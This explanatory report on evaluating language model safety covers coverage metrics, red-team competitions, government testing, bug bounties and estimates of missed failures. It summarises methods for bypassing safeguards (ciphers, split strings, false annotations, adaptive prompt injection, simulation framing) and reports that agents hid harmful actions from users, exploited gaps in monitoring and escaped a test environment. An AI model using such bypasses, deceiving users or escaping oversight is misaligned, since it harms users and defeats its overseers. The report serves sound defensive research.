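In the main experiment, the researchers took a suite of harmful prompts and added the same number of new prompts of four kinds. They compared RACC with five neuron-level criteria that *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (2024) identified as workable for large models. The table gives the average change for three 7B models on two collections of harmful prompts.

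| Change in coverage (%) | RACC, SorryBench | Neurons, SorryBench | RACC, ORBench | Neurons, ORBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More harmful prompts | +5.8 | +8.8 | +11.0 | +7.9 |
| Rewordings of old prompts | +1.7 | +7.8 | +6.7 | +21.7 |
| Harmless prompts | +0.8 | +21.6 | +2.7 | +43.3 |
| Successful jailbreaks | +7.7 | +9.6 | +17.9 | +12.9 |

Harmless prompts raised neuron-level coverage far more than jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what it should refuse. This is a serious defect for a team that wants to test refusals. The shop might not consider it one, because most of its failures will probably come from ordinary questions, which RACC is designed to ignore.

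The researchers also used RACC to sort prompts. From a pool in which half the prompts were rewordings or harmless, they picked the batches that added the most coverage. On SorryBench, picking by RACC's single-direction criteria had found 74.7% of the useful prompts by the halfway point, compared with 25.3% for the neuron-level criteria and about half that would be expected from picking at random.

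The evidence that RACC recognizes jailbreaks is weaker. Wei, Zhang and colleagues write that jailbreaks raise the single-direction criteria more than ordinary harmful prompts do in every setting they tried. Their table for Vicuna on SorryBench shows the reverse in 11 of 12 settings and a tie in the other. In one case study, the prompt that raised pair coverage most was a question about how the model protects user data from hackers, which sounds harmless. All 100 calibration prompts are harmful, which may explain these results. The directions therefore describe how harmful prompts differ from one another, and nothing in the calculation separates harmful prompts from harmless ones.

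The calibration prompts also limit what RACC can detect. When the researchers tested categories of harm absent from the calibration set, coverage was 25.1% lower than for categories in the set. They present this as proof that RACC measures the intended concepts, but it means that a suite that tests a new kind of harm may score worse than one that repeats familiar kinds. RACC requires access to the model's hidden states, which a company using the model through an API usually can't see.

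The two studies seem to disagree about diversity. When Wei, Zhang and colleagues increased the number of harm categories in a 100-prompt suite from two to ten, neuron-level coverage rose by only 1.1%, while RACC rose by 52.2%. However, they left out the criteria based on training ranges, which were among the most reliable that Ren and colleagues tested, because finding those ranges would require running a large model on its whole training set. Their simple neuron criterion also used a threshold of 0.25, at which the two-category suite already activated about 99% of neurons.

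### Coverage of a list of threats

Testers without access to the model's internals can count categories instead. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, built a program that searches for failures in six categories, including data leaks, misuse of tools and deliberate underperformance. A category counts as covered if at least one prompt $p$ in the set $A$ gets a failure score $V_j$ above the threshold $\tau_j$:

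$$C(A) = \frac{1}{6} \sum_{j=1}^{6} \mathbb{1}\!\left[\max_{p \in A} V_j(p) > \tau_j\right].$$

Unlike code coverage, this measure counts a category only when the model fails in it. A model that never failed would have a coverage of 0/6 however long the search ran. The figure therefore can't show how thoroughly the search tested a category where it found no failures.

The score also stops rising after one failure in each category. On gpt-oss-20b, the full program found 47 confirmed failures, compared with 31 without its method of generating new prompts and 52 without a limit on the number of prompts. All three versions covered 6/6 categories. The category count is still useful alongside the total. Without the requirement to cover several categories, the program found 44 failures, nearly as many as the full version, but in only two categories.

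Any coarse list can reach 100% this easily. If the shop sorts messages into stock, prices, delivery, returns, complaints and everything else, six messages, one per topic, cover the list. Each test would stand for an average of about 6 × 10⁴⁰ of the ASCII strings as long as the lamp question. If the shop then divided each topic by five scripts and five lengths, it would have 150 classes, and the same six tests would cover 4% of them, though the tests would be no worse than before. A coverage percentage is therefore meaningful only alongside the list. It also leaves out any class that nobody thought to list, so statisticians estimate the number of unseen classes separately.

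### Does higher coverage mean fewer failures later?

Nobody in the studies above has shown this for language models. Neither Ren and colleagues nor Wei, Zhang and colleagues repaired a model using suites with different coverage and then counted its failures on new inputs. The suites in that experiment would need to be the same size, because larger suites tend to have higher coverage and also find more failures. With T5, for example, going from 2,500 to 5,000 texts of a single category raised coverage outside the training range from 30.8% to 35.0%.

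The evidence for a link is indirect. Test suites with higher coverage are usually more varied, and coverage-guided fuzzing found more errors per text. If developers fix the errors they find, either could reduce later failures. RACC's rankings also placed successful jailbreaks earlier. In a pool where 70% of the attempts had failed, the first half of each of its three rankings contained 110 to 115 successes on average, compared with 89 for the neuron-level criteria.

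However, researchers have doubted neuron coverage for years, mostly because of work on image models. Ren and colleagues cite two 2019 papers, *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* and *There Is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, and say the main complaint is that some coverage criteria are only weakly related to the quality of the model. Their own comparison of right and wrong copies supports the critics. If a suite's coverage rises almost equally whether the model passes or fails the new tests, the rise is little help in judging how many failures remain.

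It also makes coverage a poor target. A team asked to increase coverage outside the training range could gain about 20 points from typing errors that the model handles correctly, without finding a single failure.

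## What does outside adversarial testing add?

Red teamers look for failures directly instead of trying to raise coverage. AI companies have their own red teams but also let outsiders try, on terms that vary a lot.

| Outside testers | What they can access | Who sets the scope | Who can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracted experts | Anything from an early model without safeguards to the finished product | The developer, with input from the experts | Mostly the developer |
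| Government institutes | Unreleased safeguards, unprotected models, internal documents | The developer and the institute, by agreement | Both, though they publish selectively |
| Bug bounty participants | Usually the released product | The developer | Depends on the program; some require silence |
| Competition participants | Anonymized models in simulated tasks | The organizers and sponsors | The organizers |
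| Unsolicited researchers | The released product | The researchers | The researchers |
| Embedded evaluators | Internal systems, staff and documents | The developer and the evaluators, by agreement | The evaluators, within agreed limits |

Contracted experts may start testing long before release. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes four levels of access, each with a drawback. An early version without safeguards shows what the model can do, but that version behaves differently from the one customers will get, and the findings may be out of date by release. The released product is the right thing to test, but by then customers are using it too. OpenAI's staff choose the first topics because they have seen earlier test results, and the experts then narrow or widen them. OpenAI has published some of the results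 in the system cards that accompany its major models.

The interface also affects what outside testers can learn. A tester with API access can use a script to send thousands of inputs, while one using the consumer app sees what customers see.

Unsolicited researchers can examine whatever they choose. FireTail could publish its findings on tag characters even though Google declined to act on them. But such researchers normally can't look inside the product to see why an attack worked.

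### Why outsiders find different failures

A test suite contains only the inputs its writers thought of. If the shop's five testers all type English on the same kind of keyboard, they probably won't send a Cyrillic "а" by accident, and they may not think to send one on purpose.

Ahmad and colleagues give four reasons for bringing in outsiders: they discover new risks, find ways around existing safeguards, know things that the developer's staff don't, and have less of a conflict of interest. OpenAI considers profession, education, gender, age, location and languages when it puts together a group of testers. Testers of GPT-4o's speech feature found that the model sometimes answered in an imitation of the user's voice. Testers of the image generator DALL-E found "visual synonyms", a type of request that got sexual images past the safeguards, and OpenAI strengthened those safeguards before release.

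A larger group of testers is also more likely to find a failure, even if none of them is an expert. Suppose one person in 200 has a habit that exposes a certain failure, such as ending every product question with a particular emoticon. A team of five has a 2.5% chance of including such a person (1 − 0.995⁵). A group of 464, the size of one recent competition, has a 90% chance. These figures treat the testers as independent draws from the population, which overstates the chance for the team of five because colleagues tend to have similar habits.

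Developers can turn an outsider's discovery into a permanent test. After red teamers found that GPT-4 could encode and decode text in variants of Base64, OpenAI developed further evaluations of whether one model could encrypt or compress a text and another could decrypt it. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI had GPT-4 generate many more prompts from the ones red teamers had written, which is much cheaper than hiring the experts again. But the generated prompts are probably similar to the originals, so they test the known weakness thoroughly and are less likely to reveal a different one.

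### Fixed tests and adaptive testers

Human testers can adapt each message to the model's previous answer, while a fixed test suite sends the same inputs whatever the model says. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection (instructions that an attacker plants in text the model will read). In their original evaluations, most of the defenses had attack success rates near zero. When the attacks were adjusted to each defense's responses, most of the rates rose above 90%.

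Two of the defenses try to keep the model following the user's request. Spotlighting marks the trusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the request after the untrusted text. Attack success rates were as low as 1% with a fixed set of attacks but rose above 95% for both defenses with an adaptive search. For MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%. PIGuard held up best among the filters, but the search still succeeded against it 71% of the time.

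These rates probably count scenarios in which the search eventually found a successful attack, so they aren't comparable with the share of single messages that succeed. The attackers also had generous resources. Nasr and colleagues tested whether a defense could be broken, not how many resources that would take. When they attacked filters, their search program had access to the filter's confidence score, which ordinary attackers often can't see. The researchers accept that filters remain useful against unsophisticated attacks.

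They also held an online competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected subset of scenarios and defenses, the participants succeeded in 100% of cases and the automated search in 69%. The participants' figure combines everyone's attempts, so it doesn't show that a typical person beats the automated search. But a company relying on the automated search alone would have missed almost a third of the cases in which an attack was possible.

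### What government testers found

Government institutes combine adaptive testing with much deeper access. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models under voluntary agreements with developers. UK AISI says this work should help governments understand AI risks and developers make their systems more secure.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the two organizations tested Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic's filters for detecting jailbreaks. The testers received prototypes before launch, models with every level of protection from none to full, and internal documents that included known weaknesses. They could also see the classifiers' scores, whereas an ordinary user learns only that a message was blocked. If the score dropped from, say, 0.95 to 0.80,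 a tester would know that the last change to the message had helped, even if it was still blocked.

| What the testers found | What Anthropic says it did |
|---|---|
| False annotations, such as a claim that a person had reviewed the text, got past the classifiers | Patched the weakness |
| A universal jailbreak (one that works for many forbidden requests) encoded the harmful conversation | Restructured the safeguards |
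| Ciphers, character substitutions and other disguises got past the classifiers | Improved detection |
| Harmful strings passed when split into harmless-looking pieces in a longer text | Improved the filters |
| An automated system turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one | Started using the result to improve the safeguards |

Disguised text appears in three of the five rows. Anthropic's own testers could have tried common ciphers and substitutions from a list, but no ready-made list would have contained the split strings, which were tailored to Anthropic's defenses. The encoded jailbreak had the largest effect, because Anthropic decided that patching it would leave similar attacks open and instead changed how its safeguards fit together.

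Anthropic also says its systems can now block disguised harmful content "regardless of encoding method". It gives no detection rates, and the claim is hard to believe as stated, because senders can nest encodings or invent new ones.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes a failure that would have been hard to find with ordinary security testing or prompt testing alone. CAISI discovered two conventional software vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for the user. The team first thought that attackers couldn't exploit them, but then found that they became dangerous when combined with an attack that hijacked the AI agent. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the agent's computer session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the problem within one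 business day.

UK AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse and supplied more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some described flaws in the product's configuration that let harmful content in or out without triggering moderation, which a test of the model alone would not have revealed.

OpenAI points out that the testers had advantages real attackers lack. They could read the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, and OpenAI had switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. By the end of testing, finding a universal attack took sophisticated techniques and set off so many moderation flags that a real attacker would probably have been banned before finding one. According to OpenAI, UK AISI believes the safeguards became substantially stronger.

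Both accounts come from the companies under test, and neither gives the number of weaknesses that remained. The institutes can also publish results. NIST, which includes CAISI, has released selected findings from joint tests with the British institute.

### Two large competitions

Competitions give each participant much less access, but bring in many more people. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on one that the company Gray Swan AI held in March and April 2025. UK AISI sponsored it together with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others, so some of the sponsors had made the models under attack. Participants didn't know which model they were attacking. They tried to make AI agents with simulated tools break their rules in 44 scenarios, for example by disclosing another patient's medical records. An automated judge gave the first verdict, and participants could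 appeal to human experts.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later competition on the same platform. Participants controlled only part of some outside material that the agent read, such as an email, a code file or a web page, and could no longer talk to the agent directly. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and then hid this from the user in its final answer.

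| | First competition | Second competition |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Attempts | about 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per attempt | about 3.4% | 3.2% |
| Successes per session | 12.7% | not given |
| Successes per attack submitted for judging | not given | 12.8% |
| Behaviors on which a model failed at least once | 100% for every model | 35% to 100%, depending on the model |

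The 12.7% and the 12.8% measure different things. The organizers of the first competition divided successes by user sessions, each of which could contain several attempts. In the second, participants saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit the attack for judging. The 12.8% therefore leaves out the three quarters of attempts that nobody submitted, most of which had presumably failed. Even the two rates per attempt don't show that models improved between the competitions, because the tasks, the models and the definition of success all changed.

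### Per attempt, per session, per behavior

Suppose the shop invites people to try to make its assistant break any of ten rules. They run 100 sessions with four attempts each. Twelve attempts succeed, each in a different session, and nine of the ten rules are broken. The same results give a failure rate of 3% per attempt (12 of 400), 12% per session (12 of 100) and 90% per rule (9 of 10).

The rate per attempt measures how often one adversarial message works. It falls if many beginners take part, even though the assistant hasn't become any safer. The rate per session measures how often a person who sits down to attack the assistant succeeds, and it rises if people are more patient. The rate per behavior (here, per rule) records only whether anyone ever succeeded. It can't fall as the number of attempts grows, so it means little without that number. The organizers of the first competition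 turned 4,700 of the attacks into a benchmark. The models failed on 20% to 60% of behaviors after a single query per behavior, and most failed on close to 100% after ten.

The choice of rate can also change how far apart two models seem. In the second competition, attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 8.5% of attempts and those on Claude Opus 4.5 in 0.5%, a ratio of 17 to 1. But Gemini failed on all 37 behaviors and Opus on 13, a ratio of less than 3 to 1. The per-attempt rate is more relevant to a company worried about occasional, casual attempts by customers, and the per-behavior rate to one that expects a determined attacker who needs to succeed only once. At 0.5% per attempt, an attacker who made 1,000 independent attempts would have a 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

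None of these rates predicts how often attacks will succeed in real use. Dziemian and colleagues showed participants the whole conversation and the exact action they had to trigger, which a real attacker would rarely know, and they switched off most models' reasoning mode for fairness. A model's rate also depends on when it enters a competition. OpenAI's o3 joined the first one late, which may have inflated its rate, presumably because participants had already learned what worked.

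### What the crowds found

In the second competition, the number of successes against each model rose roughly in a straight line until the end. This doesn't show that many kinds of failure were left to find, because the organizers removed only exact duplicates aimed at the same model and scenario, so the same attack with one extra space counted as new. Estimating how many kinds remain takes other methods, such as comparing what separate teams find.

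Many of the successful attacks were very similar to one another. One participant contributed 63 nearly identical attacks that presented the situation to the agent as a simulation. They worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Three other groups of reusable attacks each came from a single person. A crowd therefore seems useful partly because it may include a few unusually good attackers. A company that hired 20 of the 464 participants at random would have had only a 4% chance of getting the one who made the simulation attack.

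Attacks that worked on the most resistant model were the most useful for testing others. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. None of those that had beaten Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. A team with a limited budget would therefore do better with a few dozen attacks that work on a resistant model than with hundreds that work on a weak one.

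The shop can't download the effective attacks. The organizers gave each participating company the attacks on its own models and on open models, and gave the full data to UK AISI and CAISI. They publicly released 95 attacks on Qwen, choosing ones that had failed on every closed model. Limiting the release this way is responsible, but an assistant built on a closed model would probably pass all 95, so the shop would learn almost nothing from them. The organizers offer to test models on the full benchmark on request.

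High scores on ordinary benchmarks cannot replace outside adversarial testing. In the second competition, models that did better on a set of difficult science questions were only slightly more resistant to attack. The correlation between capability and attack success was −0.31, which could easily be chance with so few models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores on those questions, but attacks succeeded in 8.5% of attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% on Kimi K2.

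### Bounties and the 50% rule

A bug bounty pays outsiders for reporting flaws and has no closing date. In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty for failures that can cause harm but don't count as security vulnerabilities. Its scope includes agents that take harmful actions, leaks of proprietary information and ways around account restrictions. OpenAI's older Security Bug Bounty had paid rewards for 409 vulnerabilities since April 2023, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*.

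For attacks in which planted text hijacks a user's agent or makes it leak data, the Safety Bug Bounty has an extra condition: the behavior "must be reproducible at least 50% of the time". If $p$ is the elicitation probability of the attack text, the rule accepts only attacks with

$$p \ge 0.5 .$$

The harm depends on how many agents read the text as well as on $p$. If $N$ agents each read it once, the expected number of hijacked agents is $Np$. An attack that works 5% of the time doesn't qualify, but on a page that 10,000 agents read, it will hijack 500 of them on average. A qualifying attack that works 60% of the time and reaches ten agents will hijack an average of six.

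An attacker can also repeat an unreliable attack. If a planted email works 30% of the time, the chance that at least one of two such emails works is 1 − 0.7² = 51%, provided the attempts are independent. It is unclear from the announcement whether the pair would count as reproducible.

The announcement also doesn't specify how many trials a report needs. In ten trials, an attack with a true success rate of 40% would have a 37% chance of succeeding at least five times, and one with a true rate of 60% would have a 17% chance of falling short of five. Close cases therefore depend heavily on luck. The attack CAISI built against ChatGPT Agent in 2025 would have been a close case, since it succeeded about 50% of the time.

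A reproducibility rule is useful because engineers can't easily fix a bug they can't trigger. Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026) cites OpenAI's view that a reliable demonstration helps engineers isolate a bug and develop a fix. The rule also keeps out reports of a single odd answer. A threshold on expected harm would serve the same purposes without excluding rare failures, but the reporter would have to run many more trials.

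Outside testers often find attacks that don't work reliably. When Dziemian and colleagues reran the successful attacks on the same models, many failed, though at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models.

### Scope, rewards and secrecy

OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty excludes jailbreaks, such as those that make a model use rude language or return information that is easy to find with a search engine. It also doesn't list wrong answers to strange text as in scope. The agent that deleted a home directory because a user typed a tilde to sound friendly might qualify as a harmful action, but a shop assistant that misreads "lamp" would not. A shop that relies on its model provider's bounty will therefore learn little about the failures its customers are most likely to meet.

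OpenAI replies that it runs separate private programs for certain harms and considers other flaws case by case if they lead directly to harm and have a clear fix. The private programs are narrow too. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) covered one model in one desktop application. It offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that got answers to all five biological safety questions without triggering moderation. In July, OpenAI (2026) made the program permanent, extended it to GPT-5.6 and later models, and doubled the top reward to $50,000.

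In November 2026, OpenAI also raised the rewards in its Security Bug Bounty. According to Help Net Security, the middle of the pay range for a flaw rated medium or worse is now, on average, over four times as high as before, and an exceptional finding can earn $172,000 with bonuses. The increase doesn't apply to the Safety Bug Bounty. It suggests that OpenAI thought the old security rewards were too low.

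The competitions paid far less. The prize pools of $171,800 in the first and $40,000 in the second both averaged about $86 per participant, or $3 to $5 per successful attack, though the organizers gave larger sums to the best participants. Prizes also affect what people look for. The first competition rewarded the number of successful attacks, the speed of finding them, and the first success against a model. Rewarding quantity makes it sensible to reuse an attack that works, while a prize for being first encourages people to try something new.

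The bio bounty's terms place all prompts, answers, findings and communications under a nondisclosure agreement. NDTV's *OpenAI Doubles Bounty Reward To $50,000 In Safety Push* reports that the permanent program still requires one. Unless OpenAI says so, outsiders can't tell whether nobody found a universal jailbreak or somebody did and OpenAI fixed it. Other companies don't hear about weaknesses their own models share, even though the competitions showed that an attack on one model often works on others.

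Ahmad and colleagues point out that publishing a little-known jailbreak can help people misuse the model before anyone has fixed it, so developers are justified in withholding the attack text. They have less reason to withhold the number of participants, the hours participants spent, the number of successes and the date of the fix, since none of these would help an attacker much. Both competition papers report the numbers of participants and successes, and the organizers of the second still kept nearly all the working attacks private.

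Ahmad and colleagues admit that outside red teaming is expensive, its results go out of date as products change, and reading harmful content all day can hurt the testers. They call for "externally specified thresholds" and accountability for the risks testers discover, neither of which a developer can provide by itself.

### Evaluators inside the company

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually on site. Inspectors already work this way in nuclear power, banking and meat production.

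In March 2026, an employee of METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. In one case, the monitoring covered only traffic that other software had labeled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so the monitoring missed traffic with a different label. Both programs can work as designed and still leave this kind of gap, which a tester who sends prompts through the API is unlikely to notice.

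The next assessment followed an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behavior. The investigators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

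Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since committed his company to hosting embedded evaluators continuously, and OpenAI's Sam Altman has promised independent evaluators employee-like access. How much this adds will depend on the terms. Charnock and colleagues want the assessments to run continuously and the evaluators to publish detailed reports at least every quarter. The developer could redact sensitive information but not findings that are merely embarrassing, and the evaluators would say whether the redactions affected their conclusions. If a serious problem remained unsolved, the evaluators would take it to the board or another oversight body. The developer would also have to publish which recommendations it would follow, so it could not keep a known flaw hidden in a private report.

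Developers worry about trade secrets, legal trouble and the time their staff would lose. The proposal addresses these concerns with supervised access, limits on what evaluators can take away, background checks and standard contracts. These measures protect the developer, but some could slow an investigation or keep evaluators from the evidence they need. The proposal therefore calls for developers to give a specific reason whenever they refuse a request.

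Charnock and colleagues focus on how developers use AI internally, so their plan would not automatically cover customers' messages. With the same access, testers could still answer questions about unusual input that outsiders can only guess at, such as whether a filter removes tag characters before OpenAI's models receive them.

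## How much of the input space remains unseen?

A list of findings doesn't show how many problems the testers missed. Ecologists have the same difficulty when they survey a rain forest. In one survey, 102 researchers spent 66 person-years collecting 129,494 insects, spiders and other arthropods from 0.48 hectares. They identified 6,144 species and must have missed others. In *STADS* (software testing as discovery of species), Böhme (2018) proposed applying the statistics that ecologists use to estimate what they missed to software testing. Each input is an individual, and its species is the class it belongs to or the behavior it causes.

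The best guide to how many input classes a sample missed is the number of classes that appeared only once or twice, because these were nearly missed too. Common classes appear in any sample, so they are little help in estimating how many are missing.

Rushby objected to extrapolating from tests because software is discontinuous, so a tested input reveals little about similar inputs. Böhme replies that these statistics don't assume continuity. They estimate how often new kinds of input will arrive, not what any particular one will do.

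### The chance that the next message is new

Suppose the shop logs 10,000 messages and sorts them into 400 classes. Of these classes, 120 contain a single message ($f_1 = 120$) and 40 contain exactly two ($f_2 = 40$).

Now take one message out of the log at random and pretend that it arrived last. It would have been the first of its class only if no other message in the log belongs to that class. This is true of 120 messages out of 10,000. If messages arrive in no particular order, the chance that the next one belongs to a new class is therefore about

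$$\hat{U}(n) = \frac{f_1}{n} = \frac{120}{10{,}000} = 1.2\%.$$

This is the Good-Turing estimate of the discovery probability, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War. Algebra gives the same result. If $p_i$ is the chance that a message belongs to class $i$, the class is still missing after $n$ messages with probability $(1-p_i)^n$. The expected discovery probability is therefore

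$$E[U(n)] = \sum_i p_i (1-p_i)^n .$$

The chance that class $i$ has turned up exactly once is $n p_i (1-p_i)^{n-1}$. Adding this up over all classes and dividing by $n$ gives

$$\frac{E[f_1]}{n} = \sum_i p_i (1-p_i)^{n-1} = E[U(n-1)] .$$

On average, the estimate is exactly right for a log that is one message shorter, a negligible difference here.

Böhme also uses this figure as an upper bound on the chance that the next input fails, if no input has failed so far. He treats a failing input as a different species from a passing input of the same class, so the first failure would be a new species. The argument holds only if the same input always belongs to the same species, so for a chatbot, the random draw that produces the answer would have to count as part of the input.

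With 10,000 messages, chance affects the estimate only slightly. A standard approximation for its typical error, $\sqrt{f_1 + 2f_2}/n$, gives 0.14 percentage points, so the true figure is probably between 0.9% and 1.5%. Estimates from small samples are much less reliable. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) gives the example of a language model that answered a question about oil-producing allies of the United States 15 times. The answers had six different meanings, three of which appeared only once. The estimate is 3/15 = 20%, with a typical error of about 18 percentage points by the same approximation.

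The proposed correction pulls unstable estimates toward 50%. In this example, it moves the estimate from 20.0% to 20.4%. With the settings used throughout the paper, it can shrink the log-odds by at most 3%, so it can't make up for a shortage of data.

### How many classes are missing

A hundred missing classes could share that 1.2%, or a hundred thousand. The statistician Anne Chao derived a lower bound on the number of unseen classes, $f_0$:

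$$f_0 \ge \frac{f_1^2}{2 f_2} = \frac{120^2}{2 \times 40} = 180 .$$

The formula can be derived from the case in which all the rare classes are equally rare and a log of this length contains $\lambda$ messages from each on average. The numbers of classes seen zero times, once and twice are then in the ratio $1 : \lambda : \lambda^2/2$. Since $f_2/f_1 = \lambda/2$, the shop's figures give $\lambda = 2/3$ and $f_0 = f_1/\lambda = 180$. Each rare class accounts for one message in 15,000, so the 180 unseen classes together account for 1.2% of messages, which agrees with the Good-Turing estimate.

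Some rare classes are always rarer than others, which pushes the true number of unseen classes above the bound. Another 1,000 classes that each received one message in a million would have added only about ten singletons to the log and raised the estimate from 180 to about 211. The shop has therefore seen the classes that account for about 98.8% of its messages, but at most about 69% of all classes (400 of 580).

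Böhme gives a formula for how many new classes another $m$ messages should bring. With $q$ for the estimated chance that a single message does not belong to a particular unseen class, it amounts to

$$\text{new classes} = f_0 \, (1 - q^m), \qquad q = \frac{1}{1 + f_1/(n f_0)} .$$

For another 10,000 messages, this gives about 88 new classes. The discovery probability would fall to about 0.6%, so the shop would have to read twice as many messages to halve the chance that the next one belongs to a new class.

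### Six programs and 8.2 months of fuzzing

To test the method, Böhme added these estimates to AFL, a fuzzer that randomly alters existing files and keeps any altered file that makes the program take a new path. Each path counted as one species. In a week-long run on an image library, the Good-Turing estimate of the expected wait for a new path rose from about 1.5 minutes after 12 hours to 15 minutes after 24 hours. Between the same two points, the time since AFL had last found a new path fell from 18 minutes to 31 seconds, which on its own might have suggested that the search was speeding up.

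The estimate of the total was less accurate at first. After 12 hours, AFL had found 4,944 paths, with 447 singletons and 70 doubletons (paths taken by exactly two inputs), so Chao's formula put the total at no less than 6,371. By the end of the week, AFL had found 5,392 paths and the estimated total had fallen to 5,408. The formula gives a lower bound only on average, and only if the source of the inputs stays the same, but AFL changes its source whenever it keeps a new file.

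The main experiment tested six open-source programs, with ten 100-hour runs on each, for a total of 6,000 hours. The table gives averages over each program's ten runs. The estimated total number of paths is the number found divided by the estimated share found.

| Program | Paths found in 6 hours | Estimated total after 6 hours | Paths found in 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| json | 2,612 | 2,646 | 2,665 |
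| libjpeg-turbo | 2,224 | 2,336 | 2,623 |
| openssl | 1,041 | 1,206 | 1,444 |
| libxml2 | 5,071 | 8,850 | 7,656 |
| ffmpeg | 2,420 | 3,370 | 2,568 |
| wireshark | 427 | 436 | 456 |

By 100 hours, AFL had found more paths in four programs than the total estimated at six hours. It also exceeded the estimate for libxml2, reaching 10,846 paths when Böhme ran it for 800 hours. Only the estimate for ffmpeg seems to have been too high, by about 30%.

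Böhme reports that the error fell below 10% within 12 hours for four programs and within 48 hours for the other two. But he measured the error against each run's own estimate at 100 hours, so it had to reach zero by then. The longer libxml2 runs are a better check. Their estimate at 100 hours was about 11,600 paths, which is at least plausible given the 10,846 found later.

The discovery probability was steadier. For any one program, it varied by at most a factor of ten across the ten runs, but it could differ between programs by a factor of 1,000 or more. A shop therefore can't use a figure measured on another company's assistant for its own.

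### A harder test of the estimators

Nobody knows how many paths a large real program has, so researchers can't easily check these estimates. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues, 2025) is a study plan and has no results yet. The researchers plan to generate 100 programs of about 100,000 lines each, in which they know exactly which parts an input can reach. They will include some unreachable code, so an estimator that always gives 100% will be wrong. They would then fuzz each program 100 times, for at least 24 hours each time, which would take one machine about 27 years, and check whether the 90% confidence intervals of 12 estimators contain the true number.

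The second half of the plan uses 32 real programs, for which the true total is unknown. Many of these estimators divide a run into sampling units, such as 15-minute periods, and record which parts of the program ran in each, instead of counting individual inputs. The length of the period is arbitrary, so changing it to 60 minutes should not change the estimated total. If it does, at least one of the two estimates is wrong. Liyanage and colleagues cite a 2024 study that applied the same check to a related problem, estimating how many artificial bugs a test suite could ever detect, and found the estimators unreliable.

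The shop also has to choose a sampling unit. If one customer sends five messages in the same strange layout, that class is counted five times and no longer looks rare, although only one person in the log writes that way. Counting each class once per customer would avoid this.

Liyanage and colleagues also mention a simpler rule from earlier work, which is to stop when there are at least as many doubletons as singletons. The shop's log, with 40 doubletons and 120 singletons, is far from that point. The image library was also far from it after 24 hours, with 42 doubletons and 95 singletons, but Böhme suggested that the researcher should probably stop then.

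### Comparing what two teams find

Logs contain mostly ordinary messages, but a company can also estimate how many flaws testers have missed. Suppose two teams test the shop's assistant independently. One finds 40 flaws, the other finds 30, and 12 flaws are on both lists. The first team found 12 of the second team's 30, or 40%. If the second team's list is a fair sample of all the flaws, the first team found about 40% of all the flaws as well. The total is then

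$$\hat{N} = \frac{40 \times 30}{12} = 100 .$$

The two lists contain 58 different flaws, so about 42 remain unfound. Ecologists estimate animal populations this way, marking the animals they catch and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

The estimate depends heavily on the overlap. With nine flaws in common it would be 133, and with 15 it would be 80. Somebody has to decide whether "misreads Cyrillic letters" and "gets product names wrong in mixed scripts" are the same flaw, and a few such decisions could easily change the estimate by that much.

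The method also assumes that a flaw which is easy for one team to find is no easier than average for the other. This is rarely true, because testers tend to share habits. Suppose both teams work mostly in English:

| Where the flaws are | Flaws | First team finds | Second team finds | Both find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English messages | 60 | 30 | 22 | 11 |
| Messages in other languages | 80 | 10 | 8 | 1 |
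| All messages | 140 | 40 | 30 | 12 |

The teams still report 40 and 30 flaws with 12 in common, so the formula still gives 100, but there are really 140. The same thing happens whenever both teams find the same flaws easy. If $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the two teams' chances of finding flaw $i$, with averages $\bar{a}$ and $\bar{b}$, the expected overlap among $N$ flaws is

$$N \left( \bar{a} \bar{b} + \mathrm{Cov}(a, b) \right).$$

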